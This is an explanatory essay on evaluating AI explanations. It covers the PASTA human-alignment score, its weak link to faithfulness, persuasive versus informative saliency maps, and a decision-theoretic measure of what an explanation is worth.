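*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated measure of this kind of approval, called the PASTA score. In the study, 24 people in India rated about 21,000 explanations of image classifiers' answers. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, including whether it matched how they would explain the answer themselves, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand. The PASTA score is the output of a small network trained to predict the most common rating.

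The score is a moderate substitute for raters. On images and types of explanation not used to train it, its predictions for the first question had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the most common rating, compared with 0.84 for an individual rater. For ease of understanding, the best version reached only 0.25. The paper says that the score ranks three saliency methods consistently with an earlier benchmark, but the score reverses the top two.

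A developer could still use the score to find explanations that people will probably dislike. For example, some kinds of saliency map scored lower for larger versions of CLIP, probably because the larger versions produce distracting bright spots in the background. Collecting new human ratings every time to discover this would be expensive.

The PASTA score can't establish that an explanation is true of the classifier, because the raters saw only the image, the answer and the explanation. Their ratings on the first question had correlations of between −0.05 and 0.11 with several measures of faithfulness, so a high PASTA score is almost no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The low correlations don't prove that people prefer false explanations, since the measures of faithfulness are imperfect too.

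Kazmierczak and colleagues used the score to choose the best saliency map for each image from several methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the maps, so choosing by the score did not reduce faithfulness. However, every candidate came from a method that examines the classifier, which limited how unfaithful to it the chosen map could be.

They removed this limit in another experiment with RISE, which builds a map by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the classifier's answer changes. They added the PASTA score to the formula that decides how much each random pattern counts:

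weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score

The method is ordinary RISE when λ is 0. At 1, the classifier's answer no longer affects the maps, which began to highlight areas the researchers describe as hallucinated and leave out others. They warn against this setting because it optimises only for human preferences. At values in between, the maps were slightly more precise, which suggests that a little weight on human approval can help if the classifier still has enough influence.

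### Explanations that are clear but surprising

Kazmierczak and colleagues defend human ratings on the grounds that a faithful explanation may still be unintelligible. They are right that people can't learn from an explanation they can't follow. A list of every activation in a network would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to believe a diagnosis.

But people can understand an explanation without agreeing with it. Saliency maps helped people predict the outputs of the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, although few people would have given that reason themselves. Raters will mark such a map down if they are judging how well it matches their own explanation, but may not if they are judging how clear it is. The PASTA raters scored explanations on both, but the applications in the paper all use the score for how well the explanation matches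 the rater's own. Developers who want to inform people would do better to select explanations for clarity, even though it is harder to predict automatically.

Plausibility can also be informative once someone knows that an explanation is faithful. The doctors were right to prefer an X-ray classifier whose map highlighted the lungs when the F-score was high, but they mistakenly kept much of that preference when the score was low.

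### How to tell information from persuasion

One test is to look separately at cases where the model is wrong. In the invented example below, people decide whether to accept or reject a model's answers.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
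| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 5% | 77% | 59% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 75% | 79% | 78% |

If the model is right 80% of the time, the two explanations seem about equally good. The persuasive one leads people to accept nearly all of the model's answers, so it does harm when the model becomes less reliable. Researchers can easily miss this if they report only overall accuracy with a good model.

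Another test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Han and colleagues could have shown doctors a map from a real classifier, then asked how the classifier's answer would change if the highlighted part of the lung were covered. A doctor who believed an unfaithful map would tend to get this wrong, even if the map looked sensible.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* takes a third approach and measures an explanation by how much it could improve a decision and how much it actually does. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and skipping the biopsy is worth 0.5.

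Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, because that scores 0.5 and always ordering one scores only 0.3. Now suppose X-rays identify a quarter of patients as having an 80% risk. Ordering biopsies only for them scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. The paper calls the improvement over 0.5, here 0.075, the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain from the information in the X-rays.

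Real doctors already use some of that information. If an ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctors' unaided decisions could score 0.545, an explanation could add at most 0.03, which is its potential human-complementary value. The behavioural value is how much the doctors' average score actually rises when they see the explanation, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.545 gives a value of 0.015.

The explanation doesn't affect the theoretic value because software computes it from the input and the model's answer, and an ideal decision-maker who already has both can learn nothing more from it. Explanations can help only because people fail to notice or use all the information they have. Researchers can therefore check whether a task leaves any room for improvement before they test an explanation on it. In a reanalysis of an experiment on judging the sentiment of product reviews, most of the explanations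 added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and none noticeably improved accuracy.

However, an explanation can have a positive behavioural value for reasons other than the information it contains. Random heatmaps improved people's accuracy at detecting deceptive texts by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for real heatmaps, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. At most a small part of the gain seems to have come from what the real heatmaps highlighted. Experiments on explanations need a placebo control like this one.

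The same method can measure how much of a feature's information readers use. In the paper's test, the decision-maker looked at features from a sparse autoencoder to judge whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information, but accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, well short of what was possible. The decision-maker was a language model standing in for a person. Repeating the task with people, and with features from more and less humanlike models, would show whether humanlike features help people use more of the information or only make them more confident.
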